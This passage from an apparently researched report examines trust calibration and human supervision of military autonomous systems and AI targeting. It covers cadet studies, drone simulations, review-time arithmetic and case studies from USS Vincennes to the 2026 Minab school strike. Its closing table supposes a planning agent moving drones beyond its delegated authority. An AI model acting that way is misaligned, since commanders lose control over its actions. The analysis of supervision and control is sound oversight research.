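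Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. They compared the cadets with 702 participants from the earlier experiment who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful look at the aircraft was enough to find the answer. Across all these trials, including those in which the AI's advice was right, the cadets followed wrong advice in 3.9 per cent and the civilians in 9.0 per cent. When the researchers counted only the trials with wrong advice and adjusted for differences such as age, sex and AI background, the rates were 8.3 and 18.2 per cent.

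The civilians scored 52 per cent in the practice rounds, barely better than guessing between two answers, while the cadets scored 77 per cent. The civilians therefore had more reason to take advice, but the adjustment also covered practice scores, so skill at the task probably doesn't explain the whole gap. West Point teaches cadets about AI and about decisions with serious consequences, which may have helped, but Kahn and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove it. Other possible explanations are that the academy selects its students and that the civilians took the test three years earlier, when fewer people had used AI tools.

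The two groups rejected correct advice about equally often, in 44.4 per cent of trials for the cadets and 45.1 per cent for the civilians. These figures probably overstate undertrust, because the researchers seem to have included people who had already answered correctly and had nothing to change. They describe selecting cases in which the advice contradicted the first answer, but they counted 516 cadet rounds, nearly all of those that should have included AI advice. Each cadet had five easier rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions involved AI advice, which gives a total of about 524. The evidence that cadets resist good advice is therefore weaker than the evidence that they resist bad advice.

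Attitudes to armed machines are more negative. iHLS's *Enhancing Trust in Manned-Unmanned Teams* describes a survey of 800 officer cadets and midshipmen at the Australian Defence Force Academy. A "significant majority" were unwilling to deploy alongside fully autonomous lethal weapons. They found safety, accuracy, reliability and less harm to civilians and friendly forces more persuasive than benefits such as lower costs. These reasons involve both performance and moral trust, so better accuracy alone might not win the cadets over. However, the survey covered weapons in general, and cadets who refuse to serve beside an unproven weapon may be trusting it the right amount.

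Trust in AI may also differ between countries. Konaev and colleagues cite a survey in which 70 per cent of respondents in China said they trusted AI, compared with 25 per cent in the United States. They warn that similar differences between allies could make it harder for them to work together, for instance if one country's commanders act on a machine's output and another's insist on checking it first.

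### What soldiers did with armed robots

In 2020, soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, tried out armed robotic vehicles in live-fire gunnery and training exercises. Brewer, Baker and colleagues (2022) studied twelve of these soldiers in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*. Four operated crewed armoured vehicles, and the other eight worked inside those vehicles as the robots' operators and gunners.

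The four robot crews each completed seven engagements scored out of 100, with 70 points needed to qualify. Two crews qualified in all seven, another in six, and the least experienced crew in three. Yet the soldiers had little trust in the robots. When they rated how far they agreed that the vehicle was trustworthy, on a scale from 1 to 7, the gunners averaged 3.5 and the operators 1.6. Both groups rated its autonomous capability even lower. Despite substantial training, the soldiers chose to do many tasks manually.

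The crews shot well but still disliked the machines, which could reflect undertrust or a correct judgment of an immature machine. Their shooting scores are weak evidence of how well the autonomy worked, because they did much of the work themselves. The displays also had technical problems, and for safety reasons the vehicles could drive only at limited speeds in autonomous mode. To tell undertrust from good judgment, the researchers would have needed a separate measure of how reliable each autonomous function was.

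The gunners also rated the robots' autonomous driving poorly, although they had not used it. Brewer and colleagues suggest that the operators may have influenced the gunners. If opinions spread this way, one crew member's bad experience could make a whole platoon distrust a machine, and one enthusiast could make the others too confident in it. A unit can limit both effects by showing everyone the machine's performance record.

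High stakes seem to make people rely on machines less. In one of Shaw's experiments, funded by the US Air Force, thirty participants each used four simulated drones to defend a no-fly zone. An autonomous partner with four drones of its own guarded a neighbouring area. Every participant started with $50, but some stood to lose $10 for a poor score and others $40. Those who could lose $40 intervened more often in the partner's area. They let fewer enemies through but did not score significantly higher, perhaps partly because kills there earned fewer points.

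Shaw concludes that people under high risk may rely too little on automation and make unnecessary work for themselves. Soldiers in combat have far more to lose than the $40 at stake in Shaw's study, so those who trust a machine appropriately in a classroom may take over its work under fire. Exercises should put crews under realistic pressure before anyone concludes that their trust is well calibrated.

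### Pilots and their wingmen

The best-known military effort to measure trust is DARPA's Air Combat Evolution (ACE) programme, which used dogfights to study whether pilots would let software manoeuvre the aircraft while they managed the wider battle. Its aims were to "measure, calibrate, increase, and predict" human trust in combat autonomy. Increasing trust can conflict with calibrating it, because some pilots may already rely on the software too much.

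Air Force test pilots flew many flights in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa for this research, according to I-Connect007's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight*. Aerospace Testing International's *AI-fighter pilot to be tested this year after successful simulations* explains that cockpit sensors recorded the pilots' physiological responses, which researchers used as clues to their trust in the AI. These signals are useful because pilots cannot fill in a questionnaire during a dogfight. But a racing heart may be a response to the manoeuvre rather than to the software.

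DARPA partly funded a later experiment on attention and trust. Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, had pilots do other combat tasks during live manoeuvres while simulated autonomous agents appeared to control the aircraft. They tracked where the pilots looked and tested a system meant to help pilots divide their attention between the autonomy and their other tasks. With the system on, the pilots performed better, reported less mental workload and trusted the autonomy more. The better performance is the most encouraging result, since higher trust could have meant that pilots had stopped checking the autonomy.

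In a newer trial, reported in *Effects of Human-Machine Interface Recommendation Accuracy on Trust* (Scielzo and Lin, 2025), 14 military pilots and 14 people with little or no flying experience each flew four missions against enemy air defences in an F-16 simulator. They used a tablet to direct four uncrewed wingmen. For each of five possible targets, the tablet showed a confidence score from the wingmen's combined sensors. Under the rules of engagement, participants were to treat a score above 80 per cent as a recommendation to attack.

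The scores were right in some missions and wrong in others, where they could lead a participant to attack a decoy. Participants could check a score by looking at each wingman's sensor data. In two missions, some fishing boats turned hostile and participants had to steer around them, which left less time for checking. The tablet also had a five-point trust scale that blinked if the participant hadn't used it for 45 seconds.

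Scielzo and Lin, who work for the simulation and training company CAE, report that this quick rating was a useful indicator of trust. They also identified measures that predicted both trust and performance. Instructors could use the rating to see when a pilot's trust doesn't drop after the wingmen start making mistakes. The trial does not show whether confidence scores help pilots, because pilots saw them in every mission.

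### Which methods improve calibration

The most direct evidence supports telling people how accurate each machine is and, after each decision, whether they were right. Shaw tested this with 161 students who supervised four simulated drones. Software labelled the vehicles each drone found as enemy or friendly, and the students could look at a photograph for up to 2.5 seconds or accept the label without looking. For some students, one drone's labels were right only 70 per cent of the time, while the other three drones' labels were always right.

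Students who received neither accuracy rates nor feedback gave all four drones similar trust ratings, although only one was unreliable. Students who received both rated the unreliable drone lower and the others higher. Their trust was better calibrated, but they did not perform the task significantly better. Because they received the rates and feedback together, the experiment cannot show which helped. In a flight of several escorts, one faulty jet could make a commander doubt the others unless the display shows each aircraft's record separately.

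A general statement about testing can also influence people. The West Point cadets changed their answers nearly twice as often when the researchers described the adviser as extensively tested, and it made little difference whether the adviser was human or AI. The matched civilians hardly responded to the description. This suggests that cadets pay attention to evidence of reliability, which is what their instructors want. But the description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Cadets who rely on test results will trust a machine the right amount only if the results are honest and cover the conditions they fight in.

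The case for explanations is less clear. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which the most effective designs encouraged people to question the machine's output and check it independently. Explanations that were too simple or too demanding could increase misplaced trust, especially among people who knew little about AI. Wood adds that when a machine gives no explanations, it is at least obvious that people must judge for themselves, whereas if it gives wrong ones, they may stop trusting it altogether.

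An explanation is probably most useful when it helps someone predict or check what the machine does. Konaev and colleagues describe a soldier in a partly uncrewed convoy who needs to know what the vehicle behind will do if it meets an obstacle. The sensor data on Scielzo and Lin's tablet similarly let a pilot see whether the data from all four wingmen agreed about a target or one wingman's data had raised the combined score. A fluent paragraph about why the target is hostile would be harder to check in the seconds available.

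Training people and robots together is a popular idea with mixed results. *This Is My Robot* (Yurkovich, 2020) tested it with 40 infantry Marines at Camp Lejeune, North Carolina. All the Marines practised with a small ground robot in a video game. One group believed they were teaching the robot how to behave, while the other played the same levels to learn what it could do. Each Marine then watched a real robot search a courtyard and a building while counting coloured blocks on another screen, which stood in for a squad leader's other duties.

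The Marines who thought they had taught the robot did not trust it more than the other group did. They rated it 4.8 out of 7, compared with 5.0 in the other group, and both groups glanced at its screen about 37 times on average. Of the Marines who thought they had taught it, 12 of 19 chose its autonomous mode, compared with 9 of 21 in the other group, but a difference of that size could easily be chance. They also spent about 19 minutes in the game, compared with about 15 for the other group.

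The robot had learned nothing. A hidden operator drove it for both groups. For participants who thought they had taught it, the operator copied a few of their choices, such as its speed and whether it inspected a cardboard box. So the experiment tested whether people trust a robot more when they believe they have trained it. A robot that really learned from a Marine might be easier for that Marine to predict, which could improve calibration without raising trust. Yurkovich had fewer participants than planned, so he could have missed a moderate effect.

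There is somewhat better evidence for agreeing on roles and goals. Shaw asked 60 people to defend ships from missiles in a training game, with a partner they believed was either human or autonomous. Calling the partner a teammate instead of a tool raised trust but not scores. In another experiment with 60 people, some set goals and clarified roles with the partner beforehand, while others just played a version of Tetris with it. The first group trusted the partner more and scored higher. A crew may gain more from settling who watches which sector than from calling its robot a teammate.

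Some evidence also supports letting crews see the machine fail. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, who found that people made more automation-bias errors with software that was always highly accurate than with software whose accuracy varied. This is a problem for trainers, because crews get less practice at catching a machine's mistakes as the machine improves. Instructors can compensate by adding faults to exercises, for example by feeding the escort's radar a false track and seeing whether the mission commander asks for a second means of identification.

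Such exercises can make people trust the machine too little. People tend to distrust a machine after they see it fail, even if it is usually reliable, and Shaw's students thought less of three good drones because of one bad one. Trainers should therefore explain what caused each failure and how often it happens. A crew that learns only that the camera is bad, and not that it misreads vehicles in fog, may switch it off in clear air too.

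People can also become careless as a machine makes them feel safer. Christianson, Cooke and Herdt (2023), in *Miscalibration of Trust in Human Machine Teaming*, compare this to drivers with anti-lock brakes, who drove faster and closer to the car in front. The article, by two serving US officers and a researcher, recommends teaching operators about this habit as well as the machine's limits, monitoring operators, and introducing AI in stages. The US Air Force's 350th Spectrum Warfare Wing, for instance, planned to use machine learning to speed up the reprogramming of aircraft software before relying on it to counter threats in flight. Teaching people about their own habits is a reasonable idea, but the evidence for it comes mostly from road safety, so armed forces still need to test it on their own crews.

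### Handlers instead of users

In July 2026 Wood proposed a model that would combine several of these methods. People who work with autonomous and opaque machines would act as *handlers*, like soldiers who work with combat assault dogs. A dog's handler cannot see into its mind and knows that it may disobey, so the handler relies on long familiarity to judge what the dog will do and decides when to let it off the leash. Wood objects to the centaur, which military writers often use as a comparison for human-machine teams, because the image of a fused man and horse hides the machine's ability to act independently of the person, or even against their intentions.

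The model would change training at four stages:

- *Design.* Engineers would give handlers information that they can understand and check, although handlers would not need to know exactly how the software works.
- *Training the machine.* Handlers would be present while the machine learns. They would study its data and its mistakes, and try to trick or break it.
- *Deployment.* An officer would give the handler a task, and the handler would decide whether the machine could lawfully do it in those conditions. If not, the handler would have to halt the strike.
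- *Afterwards.* Handlers would help technicians find faults and have a say in how the machine is retrained.

The second stage is the most demanding for armed forces. They usually receive a finished machine and then train people to operate it, whereas Wood wants the people involved before it is finished. A handler who had watched the escort's classifier being trained would know, for example, that its training data included few aircraft in fog. Similar knowledge produced the whole gain in the earlier example. It would also give handlers a better basis for quick decisions when they have no time to read an explanation.

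Nobody has tested the whole model. Yurkovich's experiment comes closest and found no benefit, but it gave people 19 minutes with a robot that learned nothing, whereas dog handlers work with their animals for months. Wood acknowledges that familiarity may not be enough. Pet owners often notice when something is wrong with their animals but are not always better at predicting behaviour, so handlers would also need some technical knowledge. A unit could test whether handlers predict the machine's behaviour better than ordinary operators do by asking both groups what it will do in 100 new situations.

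The analogy with dogs has several limits. A frightened dog may flatten its ears, a sign its handler can learn to read. Machines fail for other reasons, such as programming errors, jamming or poisoned data, and may give no outward sign unless engineers build one in. A dog's mistake is usually isolated, but hundreds of aircraft may run the same software, so a handler who sees one of them make a strange choice should suspect them all and report it at once.

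It is also harder to get to know several machines than one. A dog handler normally works with one dog, but each pilot in Scielzo and Lin's trial directed four wingmen. If the wingmen all run the same software, a pilot could get to know the software instead of each aircraft. But companies train much of that software before any unit receives it, so an armed force that wanted handlers present during training would have to require it in the contract. Training a large language model may use more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so handlers could realistically take part only in the later testing and adaptation.

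Soldiers' attachment to their machines is also a risk. Wood repeats the story of a bomb-disposal soldier who ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to retrieve a robot. Another soldier, in tears, brought in a damaged robot and asked the repair shop to put "Scooby-Doo" back together. Armed forces buy these machines partly so that people don't have to take such risks. Wood suggests keeping the same software with a handler and loading it into a new vehicle before each deployment, so that losing the vehicle does not mean losing the teammate. That might help, but soldiers may still grow fond of the vehicle they can see. The soldiers in Hepworth and colleagues' example might have grown fond of the vehicle that followed their sergeant.

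Software updates may be the most serious problem for the dog-handler model. A dog behaves much the same from one day to the next, but an overnight update can change a machine's behavior in ways that even its developers have not noticed. The handler's instincts would then be based on the previous version, and could be worse than having none because the handler would feel sure of them. After every significant update, handlers should get a list of changes and spend time trying to make the new version fail before they take it on a mission.

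## Supervising the machine in combat

Even a well-prepared unit needs someone to watch the machine during the mission and be ready to overrule it. For the hypothetical escort jet, that person is the mission commander in the radar aircraft, who may also be watching three other jets and answering several radios. Supervision is of little use unless the supervisor can see what the machine is doing, understands why, has time to decide and is able to intervene.

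### How supervision fails

A heavy workload limits what the commander sees. Someone with four escorts can study only one closely at a time, and one of the other three may be about to make a mistake. Jamming can also limit the commander's view, because the map may keep showing an aircraft's last reported position as if it were current. Engineers can reduce this danger by having the display show how old each position is.

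A commander can see what a machine is doing without knowing why. An escort that turns towards an unknown aircraft may be about to attack or may only be moving closer for a second identification, and the turn looks the same on a map. In *Active Trust Management for Successful Human-Robot Teaming*, Webb and Hunt (2026) recommend that teams agree before a mission what their robots will report, including when a robot should signal that it is uncertain. A commander who received a short message such as "closing to identify" would know why the escort was turning.

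Fast missiles leave a commander little time to decide. A missile flying at 900 metres a second covers 40 kilometres in about 44 seconds. If the radar needs 10 seconds to confirm the track and an interceptor needs 20 to reach the missile, the commander has about 14 seconds to decide, and may spend half of that time finding the right screen.

Operators may also have no way to intervene from the start, even if they see a drone go off course. According to *Faster, not wiser* (Moffett, 2026), AI-guided Russian drones that their operators could not control attacked the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026. Their developers had trained them to find fuel canisters, some of which were near a petrol station. One drone miscalculated its flight path and exploded beside three people running for shelter, killing them all.

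Armed forces often respond to jamming and the speed of combat by giving the machine more autonomy, which leaves the supervisor with even less to do. In the 14-second case, the commander supervises the permission to shoot rather than the shot itself. The commander can watch how the escort behaves over several engagements and withdraw the permission after the first bad one, which is useful but too late to help anyone in the aircraft involved.

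### Two minutes for each target

Targeting software usually leaves more time than an incoming missile does, because it proposes targets for people to approve. But it can propose them faster than people can check them. Suppose the software produces 120 proposals an hour and four reviewers share them equally. Each reviewer gets 30 an hour, or one every two minutes. In general:

seconds per target = 3,600 × reviewers / proposals per hour

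A careful review might use the two minutes like this, with invented timings:

| Check | Seconds |
|---|---|
| Find the target on the map and read why the software proposed it | 10 |
| Confirm what it is from a second, independent source | 30 |
| Check the age of the intelligence and look at a recent image | 20 |
| Search the no-strike list and look for schools, clinics and homes nearby | 15 |
| Estimate civilian harm and weigh it against the military advantage | 25 |
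| Check the rules of engagement and the position of friendly forces | 10 |
| Record the decision and the reason | 10 |
| Total | 120 |

These timings leave no slack and assume that every file opens immediately and that no reviewer needs a break, a second opinion or a phone call. If proposals arrive at random and reviews vary in length, the standard formula for queues gives an average wait of about 46 seconds when reviews average 90 seconds, and over eight minutes when they average 114 seconds. If reviews average the full two minutes, the queue tends to keep growing.

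If the rate then doubles to 240 an hour, the unit has to give something up:

| Response | Result |
|---|---|
| Clear every proposal with the same four people | One minute each, so half the checking goes |
| Keep the full review | After an hour 120 proposals are waiting, and the newest will wait another hour |
| Add four reviewers | Two minutes each again, if four more trained people are available |
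| Discard the weakest half of the proposals | Two minutes each again, but the unit loses some lawful targets |

When a machine proposes targets faster than reviewers can check them, shortening each review lets more mistakes through, though it is the most tempting response because nothing appears to go wrong. Suppose 5 per cent of proposals are mistakes, and reviewers catch 90 per cent of those in a two-minute review but 60 per cent in a one-minute review. At 120 proposals an hour, with two minutes for each, they would approve about 0.6 mistaken targets an hour. At 240 proposals an hour, with one minute for each, they would approve 4.8, eight times as many. For targets that aren't about to hurt anyone, it is safer to discard proposals or let them wait.

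Responsible Statecraft cites a +972 Magazine account in which people approved targets in a few seconds, much less than two minutes. At ten seconds per target, four reviewers could approve 1,440 targets an hour, but they wouldn't have time to go beyond the first line of the table for any of them.

Even a patient reviewer joins the process late. Airwars' *Anatomy Of An AI Kill Chain* divides an AI-aided attack into six stages: data collection, surveillance, identification, selection, the strike and the assessment afterwards. In its fictional example, algorithms scan satellite images for changes and flag twelve sites with unusual activity, which the military then lists as potential targets. At one, trucks have been coming and going from a disused community centre. A reviewer who first sees the site at the selection stage sees it already labelled a "target", although the software detected only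 trucks. The second check in the table is the most likely to reveal this, and it takes the longest.

### Raising and lowering autonomy during a mission

A commander can change how much freedom the machine has during a mission. The escort might attack hostile drones by itself over open sea, then need approval for every shot as it nears an airline route. Webb and Hunt call this *variable autonomy*. They treat it as part of active trust management, in which a team keeps estimating trust during a mission and adjusts either the trust or the machine's freedom. They write mostly about search and rescue, but they include defence.

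Their aim is trust that is good enough for the task at hand. The amount a task requires can change even if the machine performs exactly as before, because a mistake that would cost a few minutes in an empty building could kill someone in an occupied one. The right level of autonomy therefore depends on both trust and moral stakes:

| | Low moral stakes | High moral stakes |
|---|---|---|
| High trust | Full autonomy, as for a slow rover that maps an empty building | The machine hands the moral choice to a person |
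| Low trust | Autonomy with frequent checks | Closer human control, as for an unreliable drone flying near civilians |

Webb and Hunt, who also give the examples of the rover and the drone, illustrate high trust and high stakes with a robot that is watching a target building when a civilian needs help to evacuate. The robot can keep watching or help the civilian, and they think it should ideally pass the decision to a human teammate. The choice depends on how much the surveillance is worth and what the team owes the civilian, so a more accurate sensor would not settle it. In their view, people have to interpret values in such situations, so the robot could not reach the level of trust needed to decide alone.

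The robot still has to recognise the dilemma, and somebody has to be free to answer. If the link is down and the robot keeps watching the building, the civilian may die as a result. "Hold fire" is a reasonable default for a missile, but surveillance has no equally safe default, so the commander should decide before the mission what the robot does when nobody answers.

Webb and Hunt's case for managing trust continuously is that much research on human-robot teams concentrates on repairing trust after a robot makes a mistake. Trust can also change gradually without any obvious event, for instance when a robot moves further away or people lose track of what it is doing. A team that waits for a mistake may find that its members stopped using the robot long before. Webb and Hunt therefore propose a loop that runs throughout the mission:

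1. Measure signs of trust, such as how often people override the robot or give it tasks.
2. Estimate the current level of trust from those signs.
3. Compare it with what the next task requires.
4. Raise trust, lower it, or give a person more control so that the task requires less of it.

Measuring trust is difficult in combat. Webb and Hunt rule out survey questions that pop up during dangerous missions, which would exclude the blinking trust scale in Scielzo and Lin's simulator. Heart rate and eye movements are possible substitutes, but only if people wear the sensors.

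Another possible sign of falling trust is how people move. In an earlier experiment, Webb, Hunt and their colleagues tracked 22 participants, each of whom worked with two rovers in a space of about 200 square metres. In one condition, the researchers cut communication with the robots. Changes in trust correlated with how closely participants' movements matched those of the rover they used most. One participant said of the silent robot, "If that was a real gas leak, I'd be dead". A sample of 22 people is too small to establish that movement can warn of falling trust, and nobody has yet tested the whole loop.

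The loop could also raise trust when it should fall. Webb and Hunt would have each robot estimate how much its teammates trust it, and if that estimate fell, the robot could try to repair the trust, for example with an explanation or an apology. But a commander may be overriding an escort more often because he or she has noticed that its camera has iced over. The software should check the escort's recent performance before trying to restore trust. Webb and Hunt do allow for lowering trust, through timely warnings about what a robot may be unable to do.

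Lowering autonomy also gives people more work. If fog reduces the reliability of all four escorts at once, the commander must control four aircraft just when each needs the most attention. A unit should allow time for these handovers and keep somebody free to take them. It could also let the machine lower its own autonomy but require a person to raise it, so that a software error can't give the machine more freedom than anyone intended.

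### USS Vincennes, 1988

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civil and military airport. About seven minutes later, the ship fired two missiles at the airliner, killing all 290 people on board. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the US Navy's inquiry, which compared the recordings of the ship's Aegis combat system with what the crew remembered.

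Aegis tracked an aircraft that climbed steadily along a civil airway and transmitted a code in the mode that civil aircraft use. The crew had something closer to a set of measurements than to the correct identification that Kahn and colleagues describe. The large displays did not show whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, so someone had to read the altitude from a small screen and compare it with earlier readings.

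A crew member reported a military code associated with Iran's F-14 fighters. The inquiry thought his equipment might have picked up the code from another aircraft, because he had left it pointed at the airport. Others then wrongly told the captain, Will Rogers, that the aircraft was descending and speeding up as it approached. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after first hearing of a possible threat, while his ship was manoeuvring against the gunboats. The inquiry attributed the false reports largely to stress and to the crew unconsciously distorting the data to fit the attack they expected. It also found that Rogers might not have fired if he had relied only on the combat system's data.

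The rules of engagement allowed American captains to fire first at an aircraft that showed hostile intent. They had reason not to wait, because Iraqi missiles had killed 37 sailors on USS Stark the year before. The crew of the Vincennes radioed several times and received no answer, but some of the warnings went out on a military frequency that the airliner could not receive. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Rogers had acted reasonably on the information he had.

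Rogers could have stopped the attack at any point before launch, but he lacked an accurate picture and the time to correct it. The inquiry suggested that the large displays show "ascending" or "descending", a small change that directly addressed one of the mistakes that made the airliner seem hostile.

### The Patriot losses, 2003

Patriot is an American air-defence system that classifies what its radar detects and can carry out much of an engagement automatically. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot units shot down two friendly aircraft. The first, on 23 March, was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait. A UK Ministry of Defence board of inquiry investigated the incident.

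The Patriot system classified the Tornado as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars, and showed it approaching the battery. The system sent a coded query to check whether the aircraft was friendly and got no reply. The board thought the Tornado's transponder had probably lost power without its crew noticing.

The battery's crew had about a minute to decide. They accepted the classification and fired, killing both airmen. The board found that the army had trained them to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If they had waited, Patriot would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. Some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew had limited access to what other units could see.

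The crew were following their rules when they shot down a friendly aircraft. The rules allowed them to fire in self-defence at a track that met the criteria for an anti-radiation missile. The board found those criteria too broad, and the rules too weak to prevent a friendly aircraft from meeting them.

On 2 April, Patriot missiles shot down a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot. Investigators at US Central Command (CENTCOM), which ran the war, found that the operators had mistaken the aircraft for an incoming missile.

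The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, later reviewed Patriot's performance and found that the system was largely automatic and that operators had learned to trust the software. This suited a heavy missile attack, but Iraq fired only a few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. Patriot units therefore had millions of chances to mistake a friendly aircraft for an enemy, and even a very rare error could kill someone. The board recommended giving operators more involvement and control, which would require new displays, training and software.

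An instruction to trust the machine might have saved Flight 655, but it contributed to the deaths of the Tornado's crew. The people in charge needed a quick way to check whether the airliner was climbing in the first case, and whether the supposed missile was flying like one in the second.

### The Minab school strike, 2026

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, at least one American missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, southern Iran. Air Force Times reported that UN and Iranian officials said the attack killed at least 168 people, more than 100 of them under 12, though other counts differ. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard, on land that had once been part of the base.

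There is much less official evidence about Minab than about the other two cases. Investigators gave their findings to CENTCOM in April, according to KEYT, but an official said the command needed to look further because the failures went back years and involved several layers. More than 120 days after the attack, the administration had neither released findings nor directly accepted blame, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). The full investigation was still secret in late September. This account therefore relies mostly on officials who spoke to journalists.

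American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. Just Security describes a preliminary inquiry that reportedly attributed the strike to this outdated target coding by the Defense Intelligence Agency. The Pentagon was also using Palantir's Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who said the system helped identify priority targets and choose weapons in the campaign. Anthropic's model Claude, which was part of Maven, ranked targets by importance.

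No released finding establishes that Maven or Claude selected the school, ranked it or recommended the strike. Investigators looked into the possibility, according to Oman Observer's *U.S. at fault in Strike on School in Iran, Preliminary Inquiry Says*. In March, Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* cited former military officials and other sources who blamed the people responsible for building prewar target lists. In September, officials familiar with the investigation described a chain of failures to Bloomberg. Chennamkulath (2026), in *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike*, lists these failures as old intelligence, misclassification of the site, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems.

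The two accounts are compatible, because people can enter wrong information in a database and software can then move it towards a strike before anyone checks it. But neither the phrase "heavy reliance" nor the public evidence shows what the software did with this target.

In 2019, an analyst noticed that the site had changed and wrote a note about it. According to The Decoder, citing the Los Angeles Times, the note was missed and systems did not exchange information, so the warning never reached the main target database. Three sources told CNN that officials had bypassed repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026).

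When the Defense Intelligence Agency's data is old, intelligence officers are expected to verify the target with newer imagery or data from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), citing an analysis by The Washington Post, reported that satellite images of the school showed separate entrances by early 2016 and that an outdoor play area was visible on Google Earth by 2017. The school also had its own website.

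The third check in the invented two-minute review covers the age of the intelligence and what a recent image shows. It would take about 20 seconds. It is not clear from the public accounts whether anyone made such a check on the day, or how long the final reviewers had. The accounts suggest that a reviewer who saw only the database entry would have found nothing wrong with it.

### Is faster targeting better?

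Air Force Times reports that American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war, an average of about one every 86 seconds. This rate doesn't measure how long people spent approving each target, because the number of reviewers is secret and staff had prepared many of the targets before the war. But it explains why speed became the main subject of the debate over AI in targeting.

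Commanders say they still make the important decisions. Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, said in remarks broadcast by Democracy Now! that "humans will always make final decisions on what to shoot". He also said that AI can do in seconds work that used to take hours or days. At a Senate hearing in the spring, Defense Secretary Hegseth defended the use of AI in targeting, saying, "We absolutely have to stay ahead" (Lee, 2026, *As US military goes full speed ahead on AI*). Supporters also argue that AI can find patterns people miss and reduce their mental workload (CIGI, *When Algorithms Accelerate War, What Happens to Human Judgment?*).

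Witnesses questioned this defence before Congress on 16 September 2026. They warned that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). This was probably the hearing on military AI and human rights held by the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission, a bipartisan body in the House of Representatives. The commission's witnesses came from Amnesty International, Human Rights Watch, the Carnegie Endowment, the Institute for Innovative Governance and the University of Massachusetts Boston.

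The witnesses' warning fits the earlier cases, in which a person approved the attack on Flight 655 and people fired the missile at the Tornado. Final approval protects civilians only when the person giving it has a real chance of catching a mistake.

Accuracy matters as much as time. According to Pentagon data published in 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. Its accuracy fell below 30 per cent in conditions such as bad weather. These figures are old for AI and may understate Maven's current accuracy. But Maven would have to match human analysts, including in bad weather, before a reviewer could safely spend less time on each proposal. Ihor Matviyuk, who runs a Ukrainian drone company, told the news outlet Military Times that automatic targeting works for large offensives against targets without camouflage but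 captures fewer than half of the targets at his front. He leaves the final strike to an operator.

Much of the disagreement is about how armed forces use the time that software saves. If software prepares a target in one minute instead of three hours, a commander could spend ten minutes checking it and still save nearly all of that time. The danger comes from using all the saved time to strike more targets. Speed matters for a mobile rocket launcher, which may drive away within minutes, but there is time to check a new photograph of a building that has stood for ten years. Armed forces could set a minimum review for fixed targets and allow exceptions only when the target is an immediate threat.

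CENTCOM has since tightened its targeting procedures and expanded its use of AI to verify intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*. Using AI this way makes sense because software could compare thousands of old database entries with recent images and flag any sites that now have a playground. Semafor's sources thought AI would have been unlikely to make the original error. But the second check should not depend on the same data or software as the first.

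Representatives Don Beyer, Tom Barrett and Sara Jacobs introduced the Human Authority over Autonomous Weapons Act in the House in July. The bill would make commanders verify AI-generated targets with a source that isn't AI, according to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026). It would also require "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for intentionally lethal uses. A ten-second approval might satisfy the second requirement, so the first would probably do more to protect civilians.

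Either rule would need people to carry it out, but Hegseth had cut the staff of the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians by about 90 per cent, and CENTCOM's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one, according to Air Force Times. The Pentagon also lacks good records. When journalists and others asked about 2024 strikes in Iraq that had reportedly involved AI and killed civilians, it said it could not determine whether anyone had used AI, according to Tech Policy Press. Investigators could find out whether faster targeting leads to more mistakes if they had a log of what the software proposed, which sources the reviewer opened and how long the review took.

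## Answering for a violation and restoring trust

Sometimes supervision fails and a machine does something its orders or the law forbid. Its unit then has to decide how serious the violation was, who must answer for it and whether anyone should work with the machine again.

### Grades of violation

Armed forces already treat careless procedure, disobedience and war crimes differently. They can grade a machine's conduct in a similar way, by the kind of rule it broke:

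| Violation | Machine example | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Departure from procedure | The escort jet lawfully shoots down a hostile drone but fails to send the required message that it is closing to identify | Record it, tell the crew and correct the fault; the jet can usually keep flying |
| Action beyond delegated authority | A planning agent moves two surveillance drones from a neighbouring unit, although it may only recommend such moves | Reverse the move, remove the agent's access and check its earlier actions |
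| Breach of the rules of engagement that is still lawful | The escort destroys an enemy fighter ten kilometres outside its patrol area | Suspend its permission to fire, tell the authority that set the boundary and investigate |
| Breach of the law of war | An armed robot shoots soldiers who have clearly surrendered | Stop every machine with the same software, help the wounded, preserve the evidence and open an independent investigation |

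Legally, the violation in the last row is by the force that used the robot, not by the robot itself.

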